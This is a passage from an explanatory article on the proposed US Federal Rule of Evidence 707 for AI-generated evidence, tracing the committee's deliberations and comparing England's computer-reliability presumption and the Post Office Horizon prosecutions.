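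The committee also considered changing Rule 901. Maura Grossman, the special master in the *Broiler Chicken* case, and the former judge Paul Grimm proposed that a party offering acknowledged AI output should describe the software and show that it gave valid and reliable results in that case. Their wording implied the need for a processing record more clearly than Rule 707 does. The committee instead chose to build on Rule 702, which has the advantage of decades of case law.

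### From publication to the October 2026 meeting

The committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules of procedure and evidence, agreed in June. The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, with two public hearings in January.

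Furman's committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the members agreed that the revisions were large enough to require a second round of comments, but decided to hear from technology experts and practising lawyers before beginning one. They unanimously put the revised draft on the agenda for a small conference that autumn.

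The Standing Committee therefore had no Rule 707 to approve when it met on 3 and 4 June. Its September report to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, lists the rule only as an information item under "continued consideration" (U.S. Courts, 2026).

The evidence committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the conference as a chance to evaluate whether the draft rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

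A revived Rule 707 would take years to come into force. Furman told the committee in May that a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. Publication in the summer of 2027 would push that date to December 2029, which fits the estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Until then, federal judges have to apply the existing rules to AI output.

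### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Justice Department thinks the existing rules are adequate. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the department's prediction, in a letter to the committee, that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". Elizabeth Shapiro, the department's representative, told the committee in May that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. She added that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence.

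Owens disagreed, because federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, pointed out that a judge today could admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite's software through an ordinary witness, with no scrutiny under Rule 702. Rule 611 is a weak safeguard because it lets a judge ask for an expert but contains no test of reliability. Prosecutors might face an objection under Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. They could reply that the testifying officer is reporting the software's conclusion, not her own opinion.

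The Justice Department has a stronger case when it argues that the gap is small. Rule 707 would have changed little in the disputes described earlier, even if they had been in federal court. Cybercheck's creator testified about its findings, and an expert presented the enhanced video in *Puloka*, so the rules for experts already applied. In Arteaga's case, prosecutors did not plan to mention the face search at trial, and a rule about admitting evidence does not cover a lead that is never offered as evidence. A judge may also never examine a tool if the defence does not object, as happened with Cybercheck at Adarus Black's trial.

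Of 931 federal judges who responded to a survey, only 15 had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake, a convincing fabrication made with AI. This helped persuade the committee to wait before adopting a separate rule on deepfakes. The survey does not measure how often parties offer acknowledged AI output without an expert.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover emails, faxes and plain phone extractions. The revised draft therefore covers only "artificial intelligence". It uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition may still include simple programs with rules written by hand. Shapiro objected that many forensic tools combine AI with other technology, and that her department uses a different definition.

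Narrowing the rule could also exclude programs that need scrutiny but are not AI. The hidden function in New York's DNA software, for example, was ordinary code, not a trained model, and it is debatable whether a likelihood ratio is a "prediction". Rule 702 would usually apply to DNA results anyway, because experts normally present them. A definition based on what the output is used for would avoid some of these disputes. The draft partly does this already by covering only output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it.

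### An invitation to leave out the expert

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, supported the goals of Rule 707 but urged the committee to reject it. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The published draft described a way to admit machine evidence without an expert, and a party might prefer a printout to a witness whom the other side can cross-examine.

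The committee considered three versions in response. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another required an expert at the trial as well. The members preferred the third, which normally requires an expert but can accept convincing validation studies instead. This version greatly reduces the risk that the foundation described, though Roth understood it to allow an expert's written statement in place of live testimony. The jury might then see the printout and never hear from the expert. The draft note's remedy is to instruct jurors that machine evidence can be wrong, which is a poor substitute for questioning an expert about the tool's error rate.

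Requiring an expert in every case would be simpler, but it could hurt defendants with little money. Rule 707 would apply to both sides, so these defendants might have to hire an expert to present AI analysis that supports an alibi, which would cost much more than using a published validation study.

Other critics wanted standards written for machines. The law firm BLB&G (2026) notes that a rule too similar to the existing ones might fail to address problems specific to AI. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that with separate standards, courts would apply one test to an output when an expert relied on it and another to the same output when no expert did. His answer is sound for the rule itself, and the accompanying note can cover training data, logs and access.

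The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposed in 2026 that courts use hearsay law instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. Hearsay law is attractive for machine evidence because it requires the party offering a statement to justify admitting it. But the federal rules define hearsay as a person's statement, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that a location marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay because no person had made it.

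Furman's committee regards hearsay law as a poor fit because the usual hearsay remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Questioning the developer would help, but a developer may know little about a particular run. An outside examiner needs the processing record to learn about that run. Hearsay law would be more useful if judges made an exception depend on such records, but they would then ask much the same questions as under Rule 707.

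### The English presumption and the Post Office

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, criminal courts in England and Wales could once admit a statement produced by a computer only if the party offering it proved that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In practice, limited proof could be enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the shop's tills had been working.

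The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It considered the section increasingly impractical as computers grew more complex, and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the defence produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the machine was reliable.

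The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted about 700 people using Horizon data, and other prosecutors brought further cases. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The errors from these bugs were neither obvious nor caused by incorrect data entry.

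A sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu held the error logs and detailed transaction records. Seema Misra's lawyers complained before her trial in 2010 that they lacked the data to test the system. A jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

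The presumption was one cause, but the Post Office also broke its existing duty to disclose material that could help the defence. Requiring an expert would not have been enough. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The defence lacked access to the error logs, which would have let its own expert check his testimony.

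The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence. One difficulty was how to require more proof for complex systems without burdening every case that involves a text message or a breathalyser. The American drafters faced the same problem when they tried to exempt simple instruments.

### Who loses when the log is missing

Suppose that police deleted the log of the AI tool that named the organiser of the drug network, and neither side can reconstruct what it did. The starting rule largely decides which side suffers:

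| Rule | Who must act first | Likely effect of the missing log |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, before its repeal | Prosecution, to show that the computer worked properly | The court excludes the output unless a witness can vouch for the computer |
| English presumption | Defence, to point to evidence of a fault | The output goes to the jury unless the defence finds other evidence |
| Rule 901(b)(9) | Party offering the output, with enough evidence for a reasonable jury | A general description of the tool may be enough |
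| Revised Rule 707 | Party offering the output, to persuade the judge | The judge may exclude the output because nobody can show how the tool ran |

Under the English presumption, a missing log could help a prosecutor, because it might have contained evidence of a fault. Rule 707 would give prosecutors a reason to make sure police keep the log. Police can also insist on access to logs when they buy a tool, which a defendant can't do years later.

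The committee's separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), would require the challenger to present evidence of fabrication before the other side had to prove that an item was more likely than not authentic. This would prevent lawyers from disputing every video without a reason. But Shapiro asked how anyone could present such evidence if a deepfake is undetectable. Capra suggested looking at the device an item came from and the genuine files stored around it. To do that, a defendant would need access to the device or a forensic copy of it.
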